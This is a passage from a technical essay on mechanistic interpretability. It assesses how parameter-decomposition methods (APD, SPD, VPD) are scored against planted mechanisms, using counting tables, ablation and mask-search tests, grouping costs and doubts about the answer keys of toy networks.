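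| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Set the threshold for a mark at 0.4. Component A is correct. B is a merged component, with marks for M2 and M3, while C and D duplicate M4. No component holds 0.4 of M5, so M5 counts as missed. Rows E, F and G are empty, but only G is really dead, since E and F hold half of M5 between them. Other thresholds give quite different tallies for the same seven components:

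| Threshold | Empty rows | Merged components | Duplicated mechanisms | Missed mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A tally without its threshold therefore means little. The merged component B is the only error that appears in every row.

The shares in each column add up to 1 because the components add up to $W$, so a parameter decomposition cannot omit a mechanism entirely. A mechanism counted as missed has been split among components whose shares are each too small to be marked. A transcoder, however, can leave a mechanism out entirely.

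Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark for sparse autoencoders condenses part of such a table into one number, the *uniqueness score*. For each of the $L$ learned directions $w_j$, one finds the true feature $d_i$ with the highest absolute cosine. The score is the number of different features found this way, divided by $L$:

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{1}{L}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\arg\max_i \lvert w_j\cdot d_i\rvert : j = 1,\dots,L\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

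A score of 1 means that no two learned directions have the same best match. Learning two copies of every true direction gives a score of 0.5, although the MCC, the one-to-one score from the same benchmark, is still 1. With shares instead of cosines in the example above, components A to F have best matches M1, M2, M4, M4, M5 and M5. The six components match four different mechanisms, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

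The uniqueness score does not detect merges. It counts B towards M2 and ignores the fact that B also captures M3. A decomposition that treats the whole network as one component scores a perfect 1. Dead components also distort the score. With 20 subcomponents and five mechanisms, the score cannot exceed 0.25, however good the decomposition is, so one would have to discard the dead subcomponents first. The benchmark avoids this problem because its autoencoder has fewer directions than there are true features.

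### Marks for weights and marks for activity

The shares above describe weights. A researcher can also fill the table by switching on one feature at a time and marking the components that become active, but "active" has more than one meaning. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use two. One is causal importance. The other is the *subcomponent activation*,

$$a_c = \lVert U_c\rVert\, V_c^\top \varphi$$

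where $\varphi$ is the vector of activations that enters the weight matrix. It measures how strongly the subcomponent responds, even if later parts of the network cancel the effect.

Activations and causal importances can disagree even when the decomposition is perfect. When feature 1 alone is active in the pentagon, the subcomponent for feature 2 has an activation of 0.309 in the second multiplication, but its causal importance should be 0 because the bias and ReLU remove the effect. A table of activations would show a false merge or duplication that a table of causal importances would not, so causal importance is the better choice for counting in a network with superposition.

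Counting also detects merged opposite columns, which MMCS and ML2R can miss. In the square network, a merged subcomponent's row has two marks, whether the marks show weights or causal importance.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merges in some VPD decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, where only one circuit is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, so the sum of each group still has rank one. Eight subcomponents could then replace the 64 without raising the penalty on causal importance.

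VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is important. If a subcomponent has a causal importance of 1 on $n$ inputs and 0 on all others, the penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. Suppose two circuits are each needed on 100 inputs, with no overlap. This expression is about 1530 if one subcomponent contains both circuits ($n = 200$), and totals about 1332 if each circuit has its own. The new penalty therefore favours splitting them, whereas SPD's penalty is the same either way.

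### How APD's components die, split and merge

Braun and colleagues found that APD's components often "die" during training, meaning that no training input can activate them any more. If too many died, the remaining components would each have to carry more than one function, so they started with extra components. They used 30 spare components for the compressed computation model, and 200 components for the 100 functions in the two-layer network.

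In APD, only the selected components receive gradients from the output error on each batch, so a component that drops out of the selection gets little correction. Bushnaq and colleagues point this out in the SPD paper, and it may explain why components don't recover. In SPD, gradients reach nearly every subcomponent on every input, including subcomponents with a causal importance of zero.

The two-layer decomposition had more faults than the one-layer decomposition, including more components that carried two functions. Braun and colleagues do not report how many components carried two functions or how many of the 200 died.

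They do measure how often APD spreads one function over several components. They run APD twice on inputs with a single active feature, once with its usual selection and once with only one component allowed. With the usual selection ($k = 1.28$), the error is low for all 100 functions. With one component, it is high for a noticeable minority. These functions also tend to activate more components under the usual selection, as expected if their computation were split across components.

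Much of this is due to the surplus of selections at $k = 1.28$. A batch of 2048 inputs contains 2048 active features on average, with a standard deviation of about 45, so APD almost never selects too few components, but in a typical batch it selects about 570 too many. At $k = 1$, it selects 2048 components, which is too few in about half of all batches.

Braun and colleagues retrained APD at $k = 1$ and found fewer functions with a large one-component error. But more components fully represented two functions, because combining functions in one component helps when too few components are selected. The one-component error does not detect these merges, since a component that contains two complete functions gives the right output for each. An APD run can therefore improve on this test while merging more functions.

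The test is meant to measure how far components partly represent a secondary function, but it does so only indirectly. If part of function 7 sits in the component for function 12, then column 7 and row 12 each have two marks. If that part sits in one of the 30 spare components instead, column 7 still has two marks but no row does, and the error is the same.

Forcing each component to have rank one in every layer largely fixed both problems in the two-layer network. Braun and colleagues explain that a component would need a higher rank to represent two functions fully. This is true of the two-layer network if the functions use different patterns of neurons, but the square network and the 64 circuits show that it is not true in general.

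### SPD's counts and the inserted identity matrix

In the error table for SPD's run on TMS 5-2, each column has one mark and 15 of the 20 rows are dead. Bushnaq and colleagues say this result holds across training seeds.

The model with the inserted identity matrix is a harder test of counting. SPD found exactly the expected number of subcomponents in both versions, 7 for the small one and 50 for the large one. APD failed to find the ground truth, but the paper does not describe how, so it is unclear whether APD merged mechanisms, duplicated them or did something else.

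The small version shows why a method might use more than two parts for the identity matrix, and why SPD should not. Suppose a method used five parts, $w_c w_c^\top$ for each column $w_c$ of the pentagon. Each part passes its own column on unchanged, so an input with one active feature would need only one part, and a transcoder could gain from this. But the five parts sum to 2.5 times the identity. Multiplying each by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then each part passes on only 40 percent of its column, and the network needs all five on every active input, when two subcomponents would be enough.

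Any two subcomponents that sum to the identity matrix are correct under the answer key, so comparing either one alone with a planted direction is meaningless. Their sum should be compared with the identity matrix instead.

### The grid of causal importances

For the compressed computation model, Bushnaq and colleagues publish something close to the error table. They set one input to 0.75 and all others to zero, record the causal importance of every subcomponent, and repeat this for each of the 100 inputs. This gives a grid of features by subcomponents, with a value from 0 to 1 in each cell.

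They then sort the subcomponents by choosing, for each feature in turn, the unused subcomponent with the highest causal importance. This sorting would produce a rough diagonal in any grid, so the evidence is how close the diagonal values are to 1 and how empty the other cells are.

They show the grid for several strengths of the penalty on causal importance:

| Penalty | Input matrix $W_\text{in}$ | Output matrix $W_\text{out}$ |
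|---|---|---|
| Too small | Several subcomponents are important for the same feature | Not the main symptom |
| Suitable | One subcomponent for each of the 100 features | 50 subcomponents, each important for many features |
| Too large | Importances on the diagonal fall far below 1 | About 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature, many with small importances for other features |

When the penalty on importances is small, removing duplicates barely lowers SPD's training loss. Any penalty above zero would make the right decomposition the best one in an idealised network with no interference or training noise, but real toy networks have both. When the penalty is large, SPD lowers a subcomponent's importance even on inputs where the network needs it. The random ablations then disrupt the network's computation, and the output error rises.

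The number of parts in $W_\text{out}$ therefore depends on the penalty. At a suitable penalty it is 50, the rank of the matrix, and the authors treat these 50 parts as one mechanism. A suitable penalty is easier to recognise with an answer key. When there is no answer key, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that some importances reach 1 on most inputs, or inserting an identity matrix into the network and seeing whether SPD recovers it as a single mechanism.

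The count of 100 for $W_\text{in}$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents in this model and could not have used more. It still shows that none died and that each took a different feature. For $W_\text{out}$, SPD also had 100 available and used 50, so that count could have been higher. In the two-layer and three-layer models, SPD started with 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix, which left plenty of room for duplicates, but it still found one component per function in the input matrices, 100 in the two-layer model and 102 in the three-layer model.

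However, the authors note that the results for these deeper models are sensitive to the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values, and they do not give a success rate. The clean grids show that SPD can find the expected number of parts in a multi-layer network, but a single run may well fail to do so.

The grid also omits some possible inputs. It tests only one positive value per feature, although inputs to this network range from −1 to 1, and it never has two features active together. A subcomponent that became important only on negative inputs, or only for some combination of features, would look dead.

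### When dead components are harmless

A subcomponent with negligible weights adds nothing to the sum or the output. Its only drawback is that it uses some memory during training, so the 15 dead subcomponents in TMS 5-2 don't count against SPD. They are even evidence in SPD's favor, because it could have used them to split the five mechanisms and did not.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to look for splitting in a network without a known ground truth. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their language model with half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents, up to about 156,000. Between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive each time, with about the same sparsity and output error. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of live parts grew almost in proportion to the number available. They report that the number of live subcomponents also levels off when VPD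 and SPD are run on toy networks with a known ground truth.

A component that is dead because no input activates it may still have large weights, and then it is not harmless. In the construction of unrelated specialists plus a remainder, the remainder holds everything about the original network that the specialists lack, but a count of active components will list it as dead if the method never selects it. VPD has a similar remainder, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and assigns it a causal importance of zero by definition. Training therefore penalises its size, and ablations include it. When Bushnaq and colleagues left it out of the language model, the prediction loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72, so it seems to contain little of importance.

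The number of live subcomponents also depends on the cutoff. In the standard run, 9,972 of 38,912 subcomponents have an average causal importance above one in a million and count as alive by that rule. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 includes the same run, but counts a subcomponent as alive only if it activates at least once per million tokens. The two rules can give different results for a subcomponent with many tiny importances. For example, a value of 0.001 on one token in 500 gives an average of two in a million, which passes the first rule, but it passes the second only if 0.001 counts as activating. The authors advise against counting activations, since many are too small to mean anything. They prefer to plot the logarithms of the average importances, where a sharp drop usually separates live subcomponents from dead ones.

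### Grouping subcomponents before scoring them

A raw count of SPD's subcomponents can show errors that do not exist. In the two-layer network, each function should have one subcomponent in each layer's input matrix, so every column has two marks, which looks like 100 duplications. The identity matrix causes a similar problem because its two or ten subcomponents are all important on almost the same inputs.

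The SPD paper avoided such errors by grouping the subcomponents by hand. The VPD paper introduces a grouping algorithm based on the idea that a good grouping gives a short description of which parts the network uses. Braun and colleagues had already made the basic argument for APD, which is that if two rank-one parts are always active together, naming them as one component takes one index instead of two.

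The algorithm first rounds every causal importance to 0 or 1, with a cutoff of 0.01. A group counts as important on an input if any of its members does. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ is important $s_i$ times and has total rank $r_i$, the cost of the grouping is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to identify the important group. $\alpha r_i$ penalizes larger groups, so it discourages grouping parts that the network often uses separately.

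Each subcomponent starts in its own group. At every step, the algorithm ranks all possible mergers by their effect on the objective it is minimizing and picks one at random, strongly favoring those that give the lowest value. The randomness helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. It merges until one group is left, then returns to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

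The larger identity model makes a convenient worked example. Assume that SPD has found the 50 correct subcomponents, that each of the 40 columns is important on 5 percent of inputs, and that all ten parts of the identity matrix are important whenever any feature is active, which is 87 percent of the time. The formula then gives these costs per input (a calculation, not a published result):

| Grouping | Groups | Cost at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Cost at $\alpha = 2$ |
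|---|---|---|---|
| Every subcomponent alone | 50 | 61.5 | 81.9 |
| The identity's ten parts together | 41 | 16.5 | 36.8 |
| Everything together | 1 | 4.4 | 87.1 |

At $\alpha = 2$, the correct grouping has the lowest objective value of the three. At $\alpha = 0.1$, putting the whole network into one component gives a lower value than the correct grouping, even though it undoes the decomposition. So the researcher's choice of $\alpha$, much like the threshold in the error table, affects how many merged components the final count contains.

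The assumption about the ten identity parts may also be too generous. SPD could learn parts that each pass on the direction of one feature. An input with only that feature active would then need one part instead of ten, which would lower the importance penalty. These parts would be active together less often, so the algorithm would be less likely to group them.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the algorithm, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without it. Their description of it doesn't include a test on a toy network, which would be a natural next step.

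### A correct count of incorrect parts

The number of components can be correct even when the components are wrong, because errors can cancel. Suppose one component contains both M1 and M2, two components each contain half of M3, and the last two contain M4 and M5 separately. There are then five components for five mechanisms, despite a merge and a duplication. The turned pentagon also has the right number of specialists, and each of the five is active for exactly one feature, so the grid of activity would look perfect too. Only a comparison of weights would show that the specialists point in the wrong directions.

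When VPD is applied to the language model, the number of live subcomponents barely changes with capacity, but the subcomponents vary a good deal between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs that differed only in random seed, the best-match cosine averaged 0.48 for the $U$ vectors and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrices. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13 and 0.01, so the runs do overlap, but far less than we would expect if each had found the same subcomponents. The authors suspect that a network may allow many equally good decompositions.

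This also weakens one of their checks for splitting. They measured the share of parts in a small decomposition that have more than one match in a larger one, counting any cosine above 0.5 between output vectors as a match. The share was 57 percent for transcoders that reconstruct a single layer and 2.7 percent for VPD. But if the best match between two VPD runs of the same size averages only 0.48, many subcomponents probably have no match at all, and the check would miss any splitting among them.

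## Evidence from intervention: ablating components and measuring the change in output

Researchers can also test a decomposition by running the network without some of its components and measuring how much the output changes. For each input, the method selects the components that the network supposedly needs. Researchers can then remove the others and check whether the selected components are enough to produce the same output.

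Removing all the unselected components at once is only one way to test whether they matter. A researcher could also remove half of them, or shrink each by a third, and either change could alter the output even if removing them all does not. Suppose two unselected components contribute +1 and −1 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the output by 1. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use a pair like this to explain why they count both components as important.

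### Removing half of APD's components

Braun and colleagues ran a direct test of this kind on the compressed computation model, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. They took the idea from causal scrubbing, which checks an explanation of a network by disturbing whatever should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct. In each run they removed 50 components, which they describe as half, apparently without counting APD's 30 spare components. They spared the components for all active inputs in "scrubbed" runs and deliberately removed them in "anti-scrubbed" runs.

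The APD experiment first sets input 42 to 1 and all other inputs to zero, and draws 10,000 samples of components to remove. The plot shows only the neurons' contribution to the output, because the residual stream passes the input on regardless of which components are removed. The components APD selects give almost the same output as the original network. In the scrubbed runs, removing 50 unrelated components disturbs the output slightly and barely affects its overall shape.

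Braun and colleagues then ran the experiment on the training distribution and plotted histograms of the error relative to the original network's output. Scrubbed runs have only slightly larger errors than runs using APD's own selection, while anti-scrubbed runs have much larger ones. They conclude that most components have specialised in one function.

This conclusion requires both kinds of run. Useless components can always be removed without changing the output, so a set of them would do very well in the scrubbed runs. The anti-scrubbed runs rule this out by showing that the components affect the output when their own inputs are active.

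Both histograms have two peaks, which Braun and colleagues attribute to components that partly compute a second function. Suppose the component for function 12 also computes part of function 7, and only input 7 is active. A scrubbed run keeps component 7 and removes 50 of the other 99, so it removes component 12 about half the time. The error is high in those runs and low in the rest. An anti-scrubbed run always removes component 7, but about half the time it leaves component 12 in place, which keeps the error down.

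If the misplaced part of function 7 were spread thinly over many components, nearly every run would remove about half of it, and the errors would cluster around one value. The errors have two peaks, which suggests that the misplaced part of a function tends to be in one other component. The plots of neuron contributions for this network were not suited to showing this because they include only the main component for each function.

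The experiment is good evidence about typical removals but weak evidence about the worst ones, because 10,000 samples cover almost none of the about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 50 components out of 99. It also doesn't test partial removal, since it either keeps each component whole or removes it entirely.

### What a search for sufficient parts can find

A *mask* is a list of multipliers, one for each part of a network, where 0 removes the part and 1 keeps it. Many interpretability methods learn a mask by gradient descent to find a small set of parts that still performs a task when the rest are removed. The search chooses among the $2^n$ possible subsets of $n$ parts by how well they perform the task. A standard objection is that it can therefore find parts that perform well together but that the network does not use.

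Choosing a mask can itself produce good performance, as training does. Researchers have found masks that make networks with random weights perform well on image tasks, although the weights were never trained and there was no mechanism to discover. The same can happen in trained networks. One researcher pruned a small language model on a nonsense task that used sentences calling for "he" or "she" but counted "is" as the correct next word after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy.

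The objection also applies to the causal importances in SPD and VPD, since they too could serve as masks. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training VPD to reproduce the output with the importances themselves as masks would easily produce almost perfect accuracy on that measure without capturing any more of the original computation.

Braun and colleagues guard against this with the requirement introduced earlier, that ablating inactive components in any combination leave the output unchanged. Let $P_c$ be the components, let $\theta^*$ be the original weights, and let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if the method selects component $c$ on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. Give each component a multiplier $\gamma_c(x,t)$ that starts at 1 when $t = 0$ and moves steadily to $s_c(x)$ at $t = 1$. Formally, the requirement is that

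$$f\Bigl(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c \gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c\Bigr) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*) \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1]$$

and that this hold for every such choice of multipliers. So the order and speed at which a researcher turns the unselected components down must not matter.

Their reply to the objection is that a mask cannot do any useful computation under this condition, however flexible the function that chooses it. A random-weight network gives useless answers with all its parts on and good ones with the mask applied, so its output must change somewhere between the two, and the mask fails the test. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues make the matching criticism that earlier methods apply the learned mask as it stands, so the parts they find are unlikely to survive partial or deliberately harmful ablations.

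The reply is sound, but it supports a method only to the extent that the method checks the condition. APD never runs the full check, and its half-removal experiment is only a spot check done after training. SPD and VPD make the check part of training.

### Random, joint and worst-case removal

SPD masks each subcomponent $U_c V_c^\top$ with a random number between its causal importance $g_c(x)$ and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues define the mask and the resulting weights as

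$$m_c(x, r) = g_c(x) + \bigl(1 - g_c(x)\bigr)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \in [0,1]$$

$$W'(x, r) = \sum_c m_c(x,r)\, U_c V_c^\top$$

For example, if $g_c$ is 0.2 and $r_c$ is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. SPD draws each $r_c$ uniformly, and one draw per training step is enough. Because masking everything at once makes training noisy, SPD also runs the network with masks on only one weight matrix at a time.

Tests of a decomposition differ in their choice of $r$. Setting every $r_c$ to 0 removes all subcomponents at once, each as far as its importance allows, as in a simple sufficiency test. SPD picks $r$ at random, and VPD uses gradient ascent to search for an $r$ that maximizes the output error.

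Three invented cases show how much the choice matters. In each, the unselected components add up to zero, so they have no net effect on the original output:

- Two components contribute +1 and −1 on every input.
- A hundred components contribute 0.01 each, half of them positive and half negative, with the same signs on every input.
- A hundred components contribute 0.01 each, again half and half, but the signs vary at random from input to input.

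The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in the output, calculated from these assumptions:

| Unselected components | Joint removal | Random partial removal | Worst removal for each input | Worst removal shared by 128 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of +1 and −1 | 0 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Hundred small, fixed signs | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hundred small, varying signs | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 | at most about 0.09 |

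Removing the components together reveals nothing in any of the three cases. Removing components at random easily detects the pair but hardly detects the hundred small components, because random errors mostly cancel. A search can find the removal that keeps all the positive contributions and drops all the negative ones.

Whether that removal reveals a fault depends on whether the signs of the contributions stay fixed across inputs. If they do, one badly chosen edit would shift the output on every input, which is a serious weakness in the decomposition. If they vary, the search has only exploited noise on one input. The VPD paper describes this second case. In theoretical models of superposition, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, and the noise stays small because the contributions are uncorrelated. An unrestricted search could make these contributions add up and change the output,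 even though the network is hardly using those circuits.

They fix this by making the search use the same $r$ for a whole batch of inputs, as in the last column of the table. VPD does this when evaluating a decomposition. During training, VPD uses less compute by keeping a set of $r$ values from one batch to the next and improving it with three gradient steps each time. The evaluation starts a fresh search because the training search may have got stuck on values of $r$ that do little damage to the output.

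During training, SPD's random masks almost never remove all the unselected subcomponents at once. If 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, the chance that random masks put all of them below 0.1 is one in 10¹⁰⁰. A decomposition could therefore do well under random masks and badly under joint removal, so a thorough test would include both. Bushnaq and colleagues found random masks sufficient in many toy settings. They saw how badly a decomposition trained on random masks could do against masks found by search only when they moved to larger networks.

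### How much robustness to demand

VPD's language-model decomposition does well under random masks and badly under a long search for damaging masks. The prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.99 with the importances themselves as masks. The search results are given as KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the original ones and is zero when they agree. It is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more. This network has no known ground truth, so nobody can check whether the large divergences after long searches come from wrongly divided parts or only from noise.

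Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs. They want a lot of it so that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of components explains the output on input A and another set explains it on input B, a network made from both sets should give the right output on each input. Without robustness, the components added for B could disrupt the computation on A, and the explanations of single inputs could not be combined into an account of the whole network.

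They do not demand complete robustness because of the noise problem. Instead, they propose considering the ablations that someone would perform in practice. For example, an engineer might remove the subcomponents that a model needs only for biology and want the model's behaviour elsewhere to stay the same. Such a removal is unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would be limited to a few inputs. They accept that a description without the inactive circuits is only *mostly* mechanistically faithful, and think the shorter description justifies this loss.

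They also point out that VPD's test is stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents belong to one rank-two component, the test only needs to ablate them together, but VPD can ablate them separately because it groups subcomponents only after training.

The practical standard fits a language model better than a toy network, because nobody needs to edit a toy network. With a toy network, a researcher can instead run the same ablations on the planted mechanisms and use the error from that supposedly correct decomposition as a baseline.

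### The answer key under the same test

In the pentagon network, that error is nonzero. The figures here follow from the weights given earlier, with every bias at −0.309, and are not published results.

With features 1 and 3 both active at 1, the full network outputs 0.309 on feature 2, as shown earlier, while $Z^{(1)} + Z^{(3)}$ outputs zero on all five outputs. The mean squared error is $0.309^2/5$, or 0.019. Keeping the whole network as one component gives zero error on every input, so a score based only on ablation error would rank that decomposition above the ground truth.

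Partial removal shows where the error comes from. If we multiply column 2 by $m$ and leave the other columns alone, the output on feature 2 becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.618\,m - 0.309)$$

This value is 0.309 at $m = 1$, falls to zero at $m = 0.5$, and stays at zero for smaller $m$. A search for the worst mask would find the full error of 0.019 anywhere in the lower half of the range. The average error is 0.013 when $m$ is drawn uniformly at random.

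The problem rarely arises in training. It requires two active features that are two steps apart in the pentagon, with values that add up to more than 1. About 2 percent of inputs have exactly two active features. Half of the possible pairs are two steps apart, and half of the value combinations add up to more than 1, so about 0.5 percent of inputs are affected. Averaged over all inputs, the answer key's error is about 0.00002, so a test that reports the average would barely show the problem. The error on the worst input is almost a thousand times larger.

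On this input, APD's gradient attribution formula, applied to the planted mechanisms, oddly gives the highest score to one whose feature is off. $Z^{(2)}$ gets 0.276, while $Z^{(1)}$ and $Z^{(3)}$ get 0.138 each. If APD could keep only two mechanisms, it would keep $Z^{(2)}$ and either $Z^{(1)}$ or $Z^{(3)}$. With $Z^{(1)} + Z^{(2)}$, the network outputs 0.691 on feature 1 and zero elsewhere, for an error of 0.115, about six times that of the answer key's selection. If APD could keep three, it would keep $Z^{(1)}$, $Z^{(2)}$ and $Z^{(3)}$, and the error would be zero.

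The planted matrices can pass the strict test if column 2 counts as important on this input. The mistake in the answer key is the claim that the network needs a column only when its feature is active. Before attributing a small ablation error in a toy network to the decomposition, researchers should compare it with the error of the planted mechanisms.

### Redundant mechanisms

A decomposition can also pass all these ablation tests and still leave out a mechanism. Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, and either is enough to produce the output. If a method selects only A, a researcher can remove B wholly or in part without changing the output, so no search will find a harmful mask. Selecting both would also pass, but it would incur a larger penalty on causal importance, so training favours leaving one out.

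Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, built a toy network to test this. Their variant of VPD decomposes only the mechanisms needed for chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each weight matrix in one catch-all component. The toy network receives a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and must copy the number to the second position. It has two attention layers, which move information between positions, followed by a linear projection to the output.

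During training, each attention layer's contribution was dropped with probability 0.4, but at least one of the two was always kept. The network therefore had to learn the copying in both layers, so that either layer could do it alone. The projection was never dropped, and it serves as an example of a mechanism without a substitute.

To look for missing parts, researchers removed each selected subcomponent twice, once from the full network and once from a reduced network containing only the selected subcomponents. If an unselected part can do the same job, it will compensate in the full network but not in the reduced one. They flagged a subcomponent when removing it raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one. They flagged many attention subcomponents and concluded that the decomposition had missed these subcomponents' counterparts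 in the catch-all component.

Neither removal alone would have revealed this redundancy. The selected copying subcomponents look unnecessary in the full network, because the other layer takes over, but essential in the reduced network, just as they would if they had no substitute. An anti-scrubbed run like the ones for APD would be misleading here, because a correctly identified mechanism would appear to do nothing.

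The test works only if the removal does almost nothing in the full network and has a measurable effect in the reduced one. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that only a small fraction of subcomponents meet both conditions. The test would therefore miss a mechanism whose substitute compensates for half of its effect. They also applied the test to two decompositions of language models. It gave preliminary evidence of missed mechanisms in the one that covered CSS, a language for styling web pages, but none in the one that covered two short lines of Python. They note that the problem also remains unsolved for methods that decompose a whole network.

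## When the list of true mechanisms is itself in doubt

A score is only as reliable as the answer key used to compute it. The pentagon's key contains one small mistake, because on some inputs with two active features the network uses a column whose feature is off. Other keys have larger problems. A key's reliability depends on whether researchers wrote the weights by hand, read the mechanisms off trained weights, or inferred them from the training task.

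### Where answer keys come from

In the hand-written trigonometric network of Braun and colleagues, each neuron receives only the number $x$ and the control bit of a single function, and sends its result only to the output, so it is clear which function each weight serves. But the network may not resemble a trained one, and Braun and colleagues suspect that this is why APD was so hard to train on it. If so, a method's failure on this network is weak evidence about how it would perform on trained networks.

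The columns of $W$ in the superposition model come from a trained network, so their values are known, and they certainly sum to $W$. But the claim that each column is a separate mechanism needs an argument. Part of that argument is the assumption that a network's weights are the sum of the weights of its mechanisms, which Braun and colleagues call *parameter linearity*.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give an example where mechanisms may not add linearly. A network must double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It stores them in opposite directions, and a single weight of 2 doubles them both. If each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the sum would be 4, so the shared weight looks more like the maximum of the two than their sum. The shared weight could be called a single component, but Olah and colleagues find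 this less natural when features only partly share their weights. Braun and colleagues had already addressed the issue, pointing out that existing theories of how networks compute in superposition do add mechanisms linearly, and that whether large networks do so is an empirical question.

The list of true mechanisms is least certain for the compressed computation model. Researchers expected 100 mechanisms because the network must compute 100 functions, but the training task only determines which outputs are correct. A network could produce those outputs in a different way, or lower its error in a way nobody intended, and both possibilities turned out to matter for this network.

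### One mechanism or a hundred in the output matrix

APD and SPD both find one component per function in the compressed computation model's input matrix, $W_\text{in}$, but they disagree about its output matrix, $W_\text{out}$. APD also split $W_\text{out}$ by function, and Braun and colleagues reported this as a success, saying that APD had recovered the true mechanisms up to a small error.

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues interpret SPD's 50 subcomponents of $W_\text{out}$ as pieces of one mechanism, which carries the output of all the neurons back into the residual stream. They concluded that APD, which all three had also worked on, gave the wrong answer.

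They say that they had originally been unsure what the true mechanisms in $W_\text{out}$ were. One mechanism per function seemed possible, and so did a single mechanism like the identity matrix inserted into the superposition model. They give several reasons for preferring the second answer:

- They believe that APD split the matrix because of a poorly chosen $k$, the number of components it selects per input.
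- Some APD components partly carry a second function, and SPD's do not.
- SPD's neuron contributions are closer to the network's and have shrunk less.
- SPD's answer seems to fit the predictions of a theory of computation in superposition, which was unpublished at the time.

The complaint about $k$ is well supported, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't explain how it would cause the error. With 100 inputs that are each active 1 percent of the time, about 63 percent of samples have at least one active input. If $W_\text{out}$ is a single component, the network needs it on all of those samples, plus one $W_\text{in}$ component for each active input. That is an average of 1.63 components per sample. APD was selecting 1.28, so it could not have used the rank-50 answer without leaving out components the network needed.

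The points about second functions and shrinkage are weaker because they concern the quality of the whole decomposition rather than how $W_\text{out}$ is divided.

Before running SPD, the researchers considered two answers possible. Afterwards, they adopted SPD's answer and described 50 as the correct number of subcomponents. Had SPD returned 100, they could have counted that as correct too. Because they settled the ground truth by looking at SPD's output, SPD's agreement with it is not independent evidence for the method. The result for $W_\text{out}$ may well be right, but it should not count towards SPD's record of recovering known mechanisms.

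The networks with two and three layers are a slightly better test. The authors expected the output matrices in these networks to form one large mechanism, for the same reasons as in the one-layer network, and SPD's results matched this expectation. But the expectation was still based partly on SPD's earlier result for a closely related network.

A linear algebra argument, which is in neither paper, would be more convincing because it doesn't depend on either method. Let $h_j$ be the list of 50 neuron activations when only input $j$ is on, and suppose that $W_\text{out}$ is a sum of 100 pieces, one per function. When only input $j$ is on, the other 99 pieces should be removable in any combination, so each of them must return zero on $h_j$. The piece for function 1 must therefore return zero on $h_2, h_3, \dots, h_{100}$. If these 99 lists span all 50 dimensions, as one would expect when the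 network uses all its neurons, that piece must be the zero matrix.

An approximate split is still possible, and APD's low output errors suggest that it found a usable one. But the error in such a split isn't automatically small. Take rank-one pieces of the form $W_\text{out}\, h_j v_j^\top$, each of which writes only in the direction of its own function's output. For these to sum to $W_\text{out}$, the matrices $h_j v_j^\top$ must sum to the 50-by-50 identity matrix. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so

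$$\sum_{j=1}^{100} v_j^\top h_j = 50$$

The number $v_j^\top h_j$ is the share of function $j$'s output that comes from its own piece. This share averages 0.5, so the other half must come from pieces that are supposedly unnecessary to the network.

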